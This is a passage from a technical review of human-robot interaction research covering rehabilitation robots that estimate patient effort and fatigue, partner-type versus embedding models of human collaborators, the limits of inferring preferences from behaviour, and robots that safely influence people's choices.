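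The names of variables can hide the difference between ability and effort. The controller in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* subtracts an estimate of the patient's force from the force needed to support the load. Its designers call this calculation "subject ability estimation", but it estimates the force the patient applies at that moment.

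Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, tried to make a fall in effort visible to the controller. They argue that when help depends only on error, extra assistance covers up for a patient who does less. Their robot therefore measures the patient's push separately and gives it its own gain:

$$M\ddot x + D\dot x = A\,F_{\text{robot}} + B\,F_{\text{patient}}$$

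$M$ and $D$ set how heavy and how damped the robot feels. The controller chooses the gains $A$ and $B$, both between 0 and 1, at every step by planning a short way ahead. It balances accuracy against unnecessary help, and raises $B$ when the patient pushes in the direction of the task.

In the first experiment, the patient's share measured by the controller rose from 0.10 to 0.88 when the instructions called for an appropriate rather than insufficient contribution. In the second, the researchers cut the contribution to 45% to imitate slacking. The measured share was then 0.28, compared with 0.60 for an error-based controller and 0.54 for one with a forgetting factor. Kim and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that their controller represents the loss of effort instead of compensating for it.

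The second experiment fed the same artificial force signal to all three controllers. This made the comparison fair, but the signal could not increase in response to the robot, as a patient's effort might, so the result does not show that patients would slack less. Force measurements also don't show why a patient pushes less, which could be because of weakness, pain, boredom or a wish to stop.

### Estimating fatigue from muscle signals

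Fatigue is one of those causes, and sensors on the skin can provide evidence of it that force measurements alone do not. In *Robot adaptation to human physical fatigue in human–robot co-manipulation*, Peternel, Tsagarakis and colleagues (2017) used electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. Their robot worked with a person to saw wood or polish a surface. It first followed the person and learned the movement, then took over the hard work when the person seemed tired.

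Their model treats a muscle like a capacitor that charges with fatigue during work and discharges during rest. Let $V$ be the fatigue of a muscle, from 0 to 1, and $A$ its activity as a fraction of the most the person can produce. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \begin{cases} (1-V)\,\dfrac{A}{C} & \text{if } A \ge A_{\text{th}} \\[2ex] -V\,\dfrac{R}{C} & \text{if } A < A_{\text{th}} \end{cases}$$

$C$ is the muscle's capacity, $R$ sets how fast it recovers, and $A_{\text{th}}$ is the activity level that separates work from rest. Peternel and colleagues set $R$ to 0.5 and $A_{\text{th}}$ to 0.1.

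They measured the capacity separately for each person by asking them to hold a fixed level of activity until it became uncomfortable. If someone holds activity $G$ for time $T$, and $V$ is assumed to reach 0.993 at that point, the capacity is

$$C = \frac{-\,G\,T}{\ln(1-0.993)} \approx \frac{G\,T}{4.96}$$

For example, a person who can hold half of their maximum for 100 seconds has a capacity of about 10. If they then start sawing at 19% of their maximum, $V$ reaches 0.3, the threshold at which the robot took over, after about 19 seconds. If the person then relaxes below the activity threshold, $V$ falls to 0.15 after another 14 seconds.

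At a steady effort, the model's fatigue value rises quickly at first, reaching 0.3 after only 7% of the time to discomfort. Peternel and colleagues chose this low threshold to keep people fresh for demanding work.

Four healthy men took part. Their average muscle activity fell from 19.2% to 6.0% of maximum when the robot took over the sawing, and from 17.2% to 4.6% when it took over the polishing. This shows that the robot relieved them of work, but the same drop would have happened whenever it took over, so it does not test whether $V$ matched how tired they were. The researchers first tried an established measure based on the frequency of the EMG signal, but it gave inconsistent results during sawing because the effort changed so quickly.

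In *A selective muscle fatigue management approach to ergonomic human-robot co-manipulation* (2019), Peternel, Fang and colleagues replaced muscle activity in the equation with estimated muscle force, so the person no longer had to wear electrodes. The robot could also turn the workpiece so that the person pushed in a different direction with less tired muscles.

Both responses are sensible in a factory but could undermine therapy. A robot that takes over at the first sign of fatigue removes the effort the exercise is meant to produce. Shifting the load to fresher muscles may lead to the kind of compensation that Kan and colleagues' system was built to discourage.

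A training robot can instead use signs of fatigue to make the exercise easier without taking it over. In *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators*, Thacham-Poyil, Steuber and Amirabdollahian (2020) adjusted the difficulty of arm exercises in this way and found that people trained for longer. This suggests that making an exercise easier as people tire can increase the total amount they practise, but the 30 participants were healthy, and longer training is only an indirect sign of benefit.

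### When the estimate and the patient disagree

In Kan and colleagues' study, the software kept inferring fatigue and calling for a stop, while the patient complained that the exercise was too easy. The therapist saw no signs of fatigue and let the patient continue. The complaint was mainly about resistance, so the patient may still have been tired at times, but both the patient and the therapist, who could judge the situation directly, wanted more exercise than the software would have allowed.

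Neither Kan and colleagues nor Peternel and colleagues compared their estimates with people's own ratings of fatigue during the task. The charge-and-recover model uses self-report only in calibration, when people decided at what point it became uncomfortable. After that, the model estimates fatigue from muscle activity alone, so two people with the same capacity and the same activity get the same $V$, even if one of them slept badly.

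*A New Wrist–Forearm Rehabilitation Protocol Integrating Human Biomechanics and SVM-Based Machine Learning* describes tiredness as subjective and dependent on mood as well as physical condition. A patient can feel exhausted while their muscles could do more, or enjoy a game so much that they do not notice their posture getting worse. In these cases the sensor's reading and the patient's report may both be accurate, because they measure different things.

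If the patient asks to stop, the robot should stop, whatever it has inferred. An unnecessary break shortens practice by a few minutes, whereas ignoring pain that the sensors cannot detect could injure the patient. Patients are also entitled to refuse treatment for reasons unrelated to fatigue. If the controller detects slacking, the therapist can ask about it later, but the robot should still let the patient stop.

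When a patient wants to continue but the controller infers fatigue, the therapist should decide. Continuing may be good practice or may reinforce bad posture, and the therapist can tell which more reliably than a model with a single yes-or-no variable for fatigue. At home without a therapist, the robot could suggest a break and offer an easier exercise, then continue within limits the therapist set in advance.

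Patients may also want more help than the controller gives them. The forgetting term reduces help regardless of what they want in the moment, which is acceptable if they have agreed to it for the sake of recovery. The therapist should explain that the help will fade and why, and patients should be able to change their minds. The therapist can advise on how hard to push, but the patient should decide, because some may accept being pushed hard for the chance to use a fork again, while others may prefer gentler sessions and slower progress.

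The controller then makes quick adjustments within limits that people set. It can respond to a weak movement much faster than a therapist can. Its settings, such as the forgetting rate, the penalty for stopping and the acceptable rate of failure, determine how hard the patient has to work, so therapists and patients should be able to see and change them. A robot can also learn from therapists how much to help, as in *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (2025), but a therapist's input is not evidence of what the patient wants.

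Kan and colleagues wanted their system to run with little or no input from the patient or therapist, because pressing buttons interrupts the exercise. The robot could avoid interrupting by waiting for a rest to ask how tired the patient felt and whether they wanted the next set to be easier or harder. It could then store the answers beside its own estimates. After a few sessions, a therapist could see whether the answers and estimates usually agreed for that patient, and how much weight to give the estimate when they did not.

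## Discrete human types compared with continuous embeddings

Kan and colleagues' rehabilitation software allows only two values for a patient's fatigue, while Wolbrecht and colleagues' controller describes a patient with 360 numbers that can vary freely. A robot can likewise represent its partner's strategy by choosing from a list or by computing a vector. Both approaches can fail with a person the designers did not anticipate.

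### A person who fits no type

Suppose a robot lists two types of partner. Type A picks the part on the left with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.1. The real person picks left with probability 0.6. Each left choice multiplies the odds of A against B by 9, and each right choice divides them by 9. The log odds of A therefore grow on average by

$$0.6\ln 9 + 0.4\ln\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2\ln 9 \approx 0.44$$

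per choice. After 20 choices, typically 12 left and 8 right, the odds are $9^4$, or about 6,600 to 1. The robot is almost certain that it is working with type A, yet A predicts this person worse than a coin toss would. Its average log loss, which penalises confident errors, is 0.98 per choice, compared with 0.69 for the coin. Watching for longer makes the robot more certain and no more accurate.

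A continuous parameter $q$, the probability of picking left, can fit this person. If every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, then after 12 left and 8 right choices, Bayes' rule gives an average $q$ of 13/22, or about 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Adding a third type that picks left with probability 0.6 would also work, because the robot's mistake came from the missing type. After the same 20 choices, this type would be about 500 times as probable as A.

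A single parameter can also miss how a person reacts to the robot. For example, a person might pick left with probability 0.9 after the robot goes left and 0.3 after it goes right. If the robot goes left half the time, this person also averages 0.6. The estimate of $q$ settles there with a shrinking standard deviation, and the robot never detects the reaction. A list of types that included one who follows the robot could reveal it.

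### When beliefs about types become correct

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses when a robot can rely on such a list. It defines a type as any program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action, so a type can learn and adapt. The paper shows that the robot's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps the same type throughout, the list contains that type, and the robot starts by giving every listed type a nonzero probability. The second condition does not hold for the person in the example.

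A robot can predict its partner's actions accurately without identifying the partner's type. In one example, two types cooperate as long as the robot does. If the robot stops cooperating, one type turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. A robot that always cooperates predicts both types perfectly but never learns which type its partner is.

The first condition fails when partners change. If a partner switches between a type that always goes left and one that always goes right, the ordinary update soon gives both types a probability of zero, because it multiplies the probabilities of all past actions. Albrecht and colleagues also studied an update that adds these probabilities. They proved that it finds the correct share of each type if the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop acting randomly. People are unlikely to meet those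 conditions, but adding does make the robot less certain. The predictions below are for the next choice after 20 typical ones:

| Method | Person who picks left 60% of the time | Person of type A, who picks left 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying, with types A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adding, with types A and B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Multiplying, with a third type at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| One continuous parameter | 0.59 | 0.86 |

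Adding helps with the person whose type is missing from the list, but it underestimates a real type A no matter how long the robot watches. The list of three types does best with both people if the designer knew to include the third type.

### When a wrong type does no harm

A bad prediction matters only if it leads the robot to a worse action. If the robot only has to reach for the side the person is more likely to pick, it correctly reaches left under type A. Now suppose the robot earns 1 point for a match, loses 3 for reaching to the wrong side, and can wait for 0 points. Under type A, reaching left earns 0.6 points on average, so the robot reaches. With the real person, reaching left loses 0.6 points on average, so the robot should have waited.

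Albrecht and colleagues compared a robot that knows its partner's true type with one that relies on a list of possible types. In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, and the task ends when both make the same choice. One robot considers two wrong types, a partner who always goes right and one who repeats left, right, right. It finishes by the second move because both types correctly predict that the partner will go right on that move. Another robot considers only a type that alternates in the opposite order, so it picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, although it expects to succeed on each move.

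Their strongest guarantee requires probabilistic bisimulation, which roughly means that the task's states can be grouped so that both robots move between the groups with the same probabilities. The robot with the list is then as likely to finish by any given time as the robot that knows the truth, even if the types on its list are wrong. Existing software can check this condition, but only with a model of the true partner, so a designer can check it for simulated partners but not for a stranger. The guarantee also covers only whether the task gets finished, and a person might care about more than that.

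During an interaction, the robot can test whether its types are plausible, which it can't learn from its beliefs because they only rank the types against one another. Albrecht and colleagues' test uses a type to generate artificial choices and rejects the type if the partner's real choices score too differently from them. In the parts example, counting the choices would be enough, since a type A person makes eight or more right-hand choices in only about one of every 2,400 sets of 20. If the types prove implausible, the robot could drop its list and follow a cautious default plan.

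In simulation, the test was highly accurate with partners who ignored the other player. It was worse at rejecting wrong types when partners reacted to the other player, because the data included only their reactions to the actions that player happened to take. Accuracy improved when the other player acted at random, but random actions are impractical for a robot carrying a table with someone.

### Inferring a partner from the robot's own view

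An embedding does not need a list, but its training signal determines what it can represent. LILI's signal was the robot's own experience, including its rewards. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added data from the partner, but only during training. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), has an encoder that reads what the agent itself has seen and done so far and returns an embedding $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct what the partner saw, $o_t$, and did, $a_t$. Training over $H$ time steps reduces

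$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert \hat o(z_t) - o_t\rVert^2 - \log p(a_t \mid z_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat o(z_t)$ is the reconstructed observation. After training, the agent needs only the encoder, so it can keep estimating what its partner is doing while the partner is out of sight.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three computer games, with ten fixed partner policies in each. They also trained a classifier to identify which of the ten policies the partner was following, which gives a direct comparison between a list of policies and an embedding. In a game where the partners used clearly different communication codes, the classifier scored almost as well as LIAM. In the other two games, it could not distinguish the policies and scored lower.

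The comparison favours the embedding, but the two methods represented different information. LIAM's embedding can include the partner's current position as well as its policy, while a type label identifies only the policy. Combining the types with a separate estimate of the partner's position might have brought their performance closer to the embedding's.

The tests used the same ten policies as training, so the results do not show how LIAM would perform with unfamiliar partners. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that LIAM's embedding becomes an average over all possible partners if the partner's actions do not affect what the agent observes. Training LIAM on people would also be harder, because a laboratory can record how people move but would need something like eye tracking to record what they saw.

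### Beliefs that a network learns

LIAM gives its policy one vector, with no separate measure of uncertainty. MeLIBA, introduced in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), trains an encoder to return a mean and a variance for each latent and gives both to the policy. One set of latents represents the partner's lasting character, and another represents a mental state that can change at every step. Through meta-learning, the agent practises with many partners drawn from a chosen distribution and learns how to update its belief about a new one. The decoder predicts the partner's future actions, and a penalty discourages sudden changes in the belief.

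One test of MeLIBA used the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The opponent was one of three types, which swerved after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. MeLIBA learned to swerve until the opponent did, which revealed the opponent's type, and then to drive straight whenever the opponent was about to swerve. The character latent separated the three types within a couple of rounds, and its variance fell as evidence accumulated. The other latent tracked the number of swerves.

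An earlier method, which gave the policy a random sample from the belief instead of its mean and variance, did poorly in this game. In a coin-collecting game, it scored 10.2 points and MeLIBA scored 10.1. Giving the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty therefore seems to help in some tasks but not others. Zintgraf and colleagues used only software partners in both games.

This variance measures uncertainty about which familiar type a partner belongs to, but not about whether the partner belongs to a familiar type. Suppose one trains such an encoder only on partners of type A or type B. The best predictions for that population follow Bayes' rule. If a person who picks left 60% of the time makes 12 left and 8 right choices, an ideally trained network would place them among the type A partners with almost no variance. The embedding has room between A and B, but the network was not trained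 to use it. A real network might produce a different result, because such a mixed record would be rare in the training data for either type.

*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for unfamiliar tasks rather than partners. Its agents assigned new combat scenarios to the closest class from training, sometimes with strong predictions. This may help when a new scenario resembles an old one, but a strong prediction does not mean that it does. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* warns that encoding a new partner's play directly can be brittle, particularly when the partner is human. Its method, TALENTS, therefore uses clusters, but the paper does not compare the two approaches experimentally.

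### Data, speed and changes of strategy

A short list of human types can be built from little data. The box-refinishing robot's four types came from demonstrations by 15 people, and an expert can write a list with no demonstrations. Embeddings usually need much more data. In Papoudakis and colleagues' games, training took 10 to 40 million time steps, including the time the agent spent learning to play. People cannot supply that much practice, so the training partners are usually programs, and the embedding may miss habits that only people have.

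With either representation, an agent can identify familiar partners quickly. Albrecht and colleagues' agent often found the right type within three to five rounds of a simple game when its list of ten types included the true one. In the game with communication codes, LIAM predicted its partner's actions with over 90% accuracy after ten time steps. Unfamiliar partners are harder. When *ToMCAT*'s agents had no earlier record of a teammate, they built an embedding from the first 100 time steps. They performed worse than with earlier records, and their advantage over agents without an embedding was not statistically significant.

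A plain Bayesian update can respond slowly when a partner changes strategy, as in the cooking example. TALENTS avoids this with its fixed-share update, and RILI avoids it by using only the last four rounds. However, a robot that quickly discards old evidence can also lose track of a partner's lasting traits. MeLIBA's separate latents address this within a game, but its partners start afresh in every game. It therefore could not represent drivers who gradually learn over 30 encounters that a car will back off.

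### The cost of planning

A robot that plans with a list of partner types has to consider its own actions, the partner's likely responses under each type, and how those responses would change its beliefs. If both sides have five possible actions, looking four steps ahead gives $25^4$, or 390,625, sequences to evaluate for each type. Albrecht and colleagues suggest evaluating only a sample of these sequences. Planning with a continuous belief can also be slow, and *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* saves time by using the averages from its particle filter.

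RILI, LIAM and MeLIBA learn how to respond to partners mostly during training, after which a policy network chooses each action directly. TALENTS does the same, although it uses discrete clusters. Its encoder and decoder took four to six hours to train and its cooperator about another 24 hours, on a server with five graphics processors. If a designer discovers a missing type, a robot that plans from a list of types can use the new one immediately, whereas TALENTS would probably need more training to learn how to respond to it.

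### Reading and correcting the variable

People can correct a robot's estimate only if they understand what it means. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot keeps a probability for each named recipe, so a cook who saw "parfait" ranked highest could reject it if it was wrong. If the robot used an embedding instead, and its third number rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the cook would not know what to correct. Plotting the embeddings may not help either, because LIAM's embeddings of a single partner policy fell into several clusters.

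A variable is readable when the designer has tied it to something people recognise, whether it is discrete or continuous. TALENTS' 11 discrete clusters have no names until somebody studies the games in them, while BAIT's continuous belief variable has a plain meaning. *ReCollab* (2025) makes its types readable by having a language model compare a summary of a teammate's behaviour with written descriptions of each type, although the teammates were software agents.

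*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether the person can carry a bulky object. Ten capabilities describe 1,024 possible partners, so nobody has to write a separate model for each. After each task, the robot samples combinations of capabilities, simulates how the team would have acted with each one, and favours those that match what happened. The method needs no practice partners, and the robot can use the estimate in the next task. A person could also correct one wrong entry without changing the rest.

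The method still depends on assumptions about what a capable person would do. The first version compared each person's behaviour with a single planned solution, but people often did something else, so someone who left the bulky object for a good reason could appear unable to carry it. Tisnikar and colleagues then compared behaviour with a variety of plans, which substantially improved the estimates on 225 recordings from 15 people playing Overcooked. They worked only from recordings, so the study did not test whether people work better with a robot that uses the estimates.

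### Comparisons with human partners

Studies with people have not shown which representation works better, because they compare whole agents. In the closest comparison, people scored higher with TALENTS than with GAMMA, which does not sort partners into types. But TALENTS also updates its estimate of the partner during play, so its clusters may have contributed little to the difference.

Other recent studies have the same limitation. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent that adapts to its partner's skill and style earned 22% to 47% more reward with people than HiPT, an earlier agent. The agent in *CooT* (2025) adapts by reading a record of its partner's earlier games. Of the 36 people who tried it alongside other agents, 18 chose it as their favourite partner, and participants often remarked that it improved as they played. The agents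 in such studies can also differ in their training partners, and the choice of training partners had a large effect in Biswas and colleagues' tests.

A fairer experiment would use the same encoder, training partners and participants throughout, and change only whether the policy receives the nearest cluster or the full vector. It should include people who play unlike any of the training partners, and record how confident each policy was when it was wrong. Until someone runs it, a short list of types with a test for poor fit seems safer for a robot that does one task and can stop when no type fits. An embedding is more attractive when people vary in too many ways to list and the designers can simulate that variety.

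## Whether partner latents estimate preferences

A list of human types or an embedding can predict a partner's behavior accurately without representing what the partner wants. Whether a latent estimates preferences depends on which distinctions it can learn in training and on how the robot behaved while collecting the data.

### What training on transitions and rewards can identify

LILI learns from a record $\tau$ of the robot's own states, actions and rewards. If the partner's latent strategy is $z$, the probability of a record is

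$$p(\tau \mid z) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\; p(r_t \mid s_t, z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's policy, $T$ gives the probability of the next state, and the last factor is the probability of the reward. Suppose that two strategies, $z_A$ and $z_B$, produce the same transitions and rewards for everything the robot tries. Every factor is then the same for both, so $p(\tau \mid z_A) = p(\tau \mid z_B)$, and Bayes' rule gives

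$$\frac{P(z_A \mid \tau)}{P(z_B \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(z_A)}{P(z_B)}$$

The record leaves the odds where they started, and so would a thousand more records like it.

A neural network cannot solve this problem, because its encoder receives the same records from both partners and has no basis for giving them different embeddings. Different embeddings would not help the decoder reconstruct the rewards either. TALENTS and PALM predict the partner's actions, so they can separate partners who act differently even when the robot's own states and rewards are the same. But they cannot separate two people who act alike whenever the robot behaves in its usual way.

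Exploration during training only partly helps. A robot that tries many actions may learn that two kinds of partner exist. But when it meets a new person, it follows its finished policy, so it can tell which kind the person is only if that policy includes an action to which the two kinds respond differently.

### Two people and two blocks

Suppose a person and a robot arm work at a table with a near block and a far block. Person A values the far block at 2 and the near one at 1. Person B values the far block at 1 and the near one at 2. Both dislike working beside the arm, which costs them 3. Each takes the block with the higher value after subtracting this cost:

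| Position of the arm | A's value for far, near | A takes | B's value for far, near | B takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the near block | 2, −2 | far | 1, −1 | far |
| At the far block | −1, 1 | near | −2, 2 | near |
| Withdrawn | 2, 1 | far | 1, 2 | near |

If the arm stays at the near block, a latent that stands for "takes the far block" predicts both people perfectly. When the arm withdraws, the latent still predicts A correctly but not B, and the robot could not have predicted this failure from the earlier data.

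Moving the arm to the far block changes what both people do, but it would not have shown which block either of them likes. A robot that alternated between the two blocks could correctly learn that both people take whichever block the arm is not at, and pass any test on new rounds of the same kind, without learning either person's preference.

The robot could also measure how strong B's preference is. If it kept the arm far enough away that working beside it caused B only 0.5 units of discomfort, B would take the near block, which would then be worth 1.5 compared with 1 for the far block. At 1.5 units of discomfort, B would go back to the far block. B's preference for the near block is therefore worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units of discomfort. The robot can learn only relative values from these choices, because B would choose the same way if B cared twice as much about everything, including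 the arm.

Without moving the arm, the robot could use human error to learn whether a person wants what A wants or what B wants, but only if it knew how careless that person was. Under the Boltzmann model that BAIT uses for drivers, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the consistency parameter $\eta$ set to 1, B would take the block beside the arm 12% of the time and A only 2%. In 20 rounds that is about 2.4 slips for B and 0.4 for A, so the robot could gradually distinguish them. But a more careless A, with $\eta = 0.5$, would also slip 12% of the time, and the robot could not tell this A from B by counting slips.

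### Wants and errors

This difficulty remains even if a robot has seen how a person behaves in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ for what the person wants and a planner $p$ that turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

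They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible set of wants. Person B's choices, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

- B likes the near block, dislikes the arm, and chooses well.
- B wants nothing in particular and follows a fixed routine.
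- B wants to do exactly what B does in each situation, and so never makes a mistake.
- B dislikes the near block, enjoys being beside the arm, and always picks the worst option.

The last description reverses every value in B's reward function and reverses the planner. It predicts B's choice correctly for all three arm positions, but a robot that acted on this description would press its arm against B and hand over the far block.

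Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last three descriptions, even though people would reject them as far-fetched. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any correct pair of planner and reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Once the policy is known, the routine-follower and the person who never errs take only a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little code.

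A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally, citing evidence that people disagree about what counts as a rational choice. The result also assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Even with these qualifications, simplicity can't distinguish the realistic pair from the reversed one, because the two are about equally simple.

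A person's beliefs, like their errors, can make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better. The same call is consistent with opposite preferences. If her thoughts were a readable program, we could tell which preference she had by looking at how she estimated Bob's hand.

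### Prediction, variation and questions

Many robots do not need to know their partners' preferences. According to *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, people coordinate every day without modelling each other in detail, and LILI does not recover its partner's reward function. For example, an arm that only has to avoid collisions can work beside A and B without knowing which block they like.

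This defence applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because a robot that plans has to compare different ways of behaving. To decide whether to withdraw the arm, the robot has to predict what B will do afterwards, and data collected with the arm in its usual position does not show this. A robot that is supposed to help B also has to determine whether B took the far block out of preference or to avoid the arm.

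More varied robot behaviour can supply the missing evidence if it creates what Ghose and colleagues call a critical decision point. In the two-block example, the predictions for A and B are identical when the robot's arm is at either block and completely different when the arm withdraws. Withdrawing is therefore the only action worth trying, and the robot can calculate this in advance if a designer has listed A and B as possibilities.

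Assumptions have to supply what variation cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour and no observation can establish them. One example is that people usually choose what they value more when nothing stands in the way. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. The box-refinishing robot's method also relied on one, since inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrations are close to the best way of getting what the demonstrator wanted.

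The robot can also ask, "Which block would you take if my arm weren't there?" To infer a preference from the answer, it has to assume that most people try to answer such a question honestly, because the answer is also behaviour, and someone who wanted a different block and always lied could give the same one. This assumption is much weaker than a full theory of people's biases.

A partner's answers can also be an unreliable guide to their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form preferences while being asked about them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are the same. Their preferences can also differ depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. B's answer about the near block would be more convincing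 if B also took that block once the arm withdrew.

### Which systems have faced these tests

The table shows what each system's latent depends on and whether researchers checked the latent under changed robot behaviour and against what people said. Ratings of the robot do not count as a check on the latent.

| System | What the latent is fitted to or inferred from | Check under changed robot behaviour | Comparison with what people said |
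|---|---|---|---|
| LILI | The robot's next states and rewards | None | None |
| SILI | The robot's next states and rewards | None | None; simulated partners only |
| RILI | The robot's rewards | None | None |
| TALENTS | Software partners' next tasks | None | None |
| PALM | Simulated patients' movements and an expert robot's actions | None | None; simulated patients only |
| Box-refinishing robot | Demonstrations in which people chose both partners' actions | None | None |
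| HERB | Whether people switch to the robot's plan | Partial: a second task | People stated their preferred goal, but not their adaptability |
| BAIT | Drivers' actions and the cars' positions | Three modes, but the "true" values came from the same model | None |
| Attention-testing car | Drivers' reactions, using a model learned from demonstrations | Yes: a probing car and a passive one | None, but the experimenters had assigned the condition |
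| Critical-decision-point cook | The person's actions, using known recipes | The robot varies its actions as part of the method | None; simulated cooks and a researcher |
| Kan and colleagues' rehabilitation software | Reaching time, control and compensation | None | No ratings, though the patient's complaints suggested a mismatch |
| Pneu-WREX | Errors in following a target | Yes: the estimate changed with the controller | None, but it varied with a clinical score |
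| Nao | People's ratings of their own state | Partial: the robot used the model in a third session | Yes |
| *Coloring Between the Lines* | Users' answers and reactions | New meals, but the same way of asking | Yes |

The latents in LILI, SILI, RILI, TALENTS and PALM come closest to the identifiability problem, and neither check has been applied to them. The two systems that were compared directly with people's statements also learned from people's statements. Predicting a person's later answers from their earlier ones is a real test, but it does not show that a robot can recover preferences by watching.

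The few checks under changed behaviour gave mixed results. The attention-testing car did well, but the estimates for HERB's partners and Pneu-WREX's patients did not reliably apply to the changed behaviour.

Learned embeddings can still contain information about preferences. ToMnet's did, but its agents planned optimally in constantly changing mazes, and robots working with people have had neither advantage. Until someone tests whether these robots' latents encode preferences, it is safer to assume that the latents predict behaviour under roughly the conditions in which the robots learned them.

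A fairly small experiment could test this. People would first work with the arm beside one of the blocks while the robot stored an embedding for each person. The arm would then withdraw for several rounds, and afterwards the experimenter would ask each person which block they preferred. If the embeddings predicted the later choices and answers better than the person's earlier choices alone did, they would contain information about preferences. If not, the robot would have to withdraw or ask to learn what people prefer.

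### Safe influence on a person's choice

When the arm drives B to the far block, it changes what B does but not what B likes. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) studies how a robot can influence a person this way without causing collisions. In the paper's simulation, a human arm and a robot arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human wants the kind of object the robot isn't reaching for, so the robot can make the human switch to a mug by heading for a bottle.

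Their controller, SLIDE, uses a network that predicts the human's next movements for each plan the robot might follow. This is a better basis for planning than a prediction that ignores the robot's plan, because it covers several ways of behaving. The controller then computes a value $V$ for each state $x$, which includes both the arms' positions and the robot's belief about the human:

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{l(x),\ \min_{u_R}\max_{u_H \in\, U(u_R)} V(x')\big\}\Big\}$$

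Here $g$ is above zero in a collision, $l$ is zero or below when the robot has reached an object, and $x'$ is the next state. The robot chooses its action $u_R$ to minimize $V$, while an imagined adversary chooses the human's action $u_H$ to maximize it. If $V$ is zero or below, the robot can reach an object without a collision whatever the adversary does. The adversary can choose only from $U$, the set of actions the network predicts are likely enough given the robot's plan. A better prediction therefore leaves fewer actions to guard against, so the robot can be bolder.

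In 1,000 trials with a simulated human, SLIDE took 1.9 seconds on average and collided in 1.9% of them. A controller that allowed for anything the human could physically do took 2.6 seconds and collided in 1.4%. A version of SLIDE whose predictions ignored the robot's plan took 2.5 seconds and collided in 1.5%. SLIDE's collision rate stayed about the same, at 1.8%, with a simulated human who never changed objects. It rose from the original 1.9% to 3.8% with one who always went for the object the robot seemed to want.

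*Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025, doctoral thesis, Carnegie Mellon University) treats this as a general problem. Robots will influence people whether or not their designers intend it, so a safe controller should predict that influence and use it to keep people safe. The thesis extends the idea to language models, where a failure can mean that a user goes over budget in an online shop or has a collision while driving. It focuses on single interactions and leaves repeated ones for later work.

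An outsider can recognise collisions and overspending more easily than the loss to someone steered away from what they wanted. Suppose a robot like SLIDE reaches for the near block, and both A and B safely take the far one. A loses nothing, because A wanted the far block. B wanted the near block and ends up with 1 instead of 2. The robot predicted both people correctly and counts both rounds as successes.

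Armstrong and Mindermann suggest measuring such a loss by regret, which is how much less a person gets of what they want than they could have. They say a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. Here the regret is 1 for B and 0 for A, but the robot can't calculate it without already knowing which person it is working with. The measure also has no natural zero point, since a robot that merely fails to correct someone's mistakes would count as overriding them too.

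### When a robot can change what people want

Over weeks, B might come to like the far block. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value something more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. If that happened, B would keep taking the far block even after the arm withdrew, and the test that should have revealed B's original preference would make B look like A. The robot's earlier behaviour would have removed the evidence that it had ever made B worse off.

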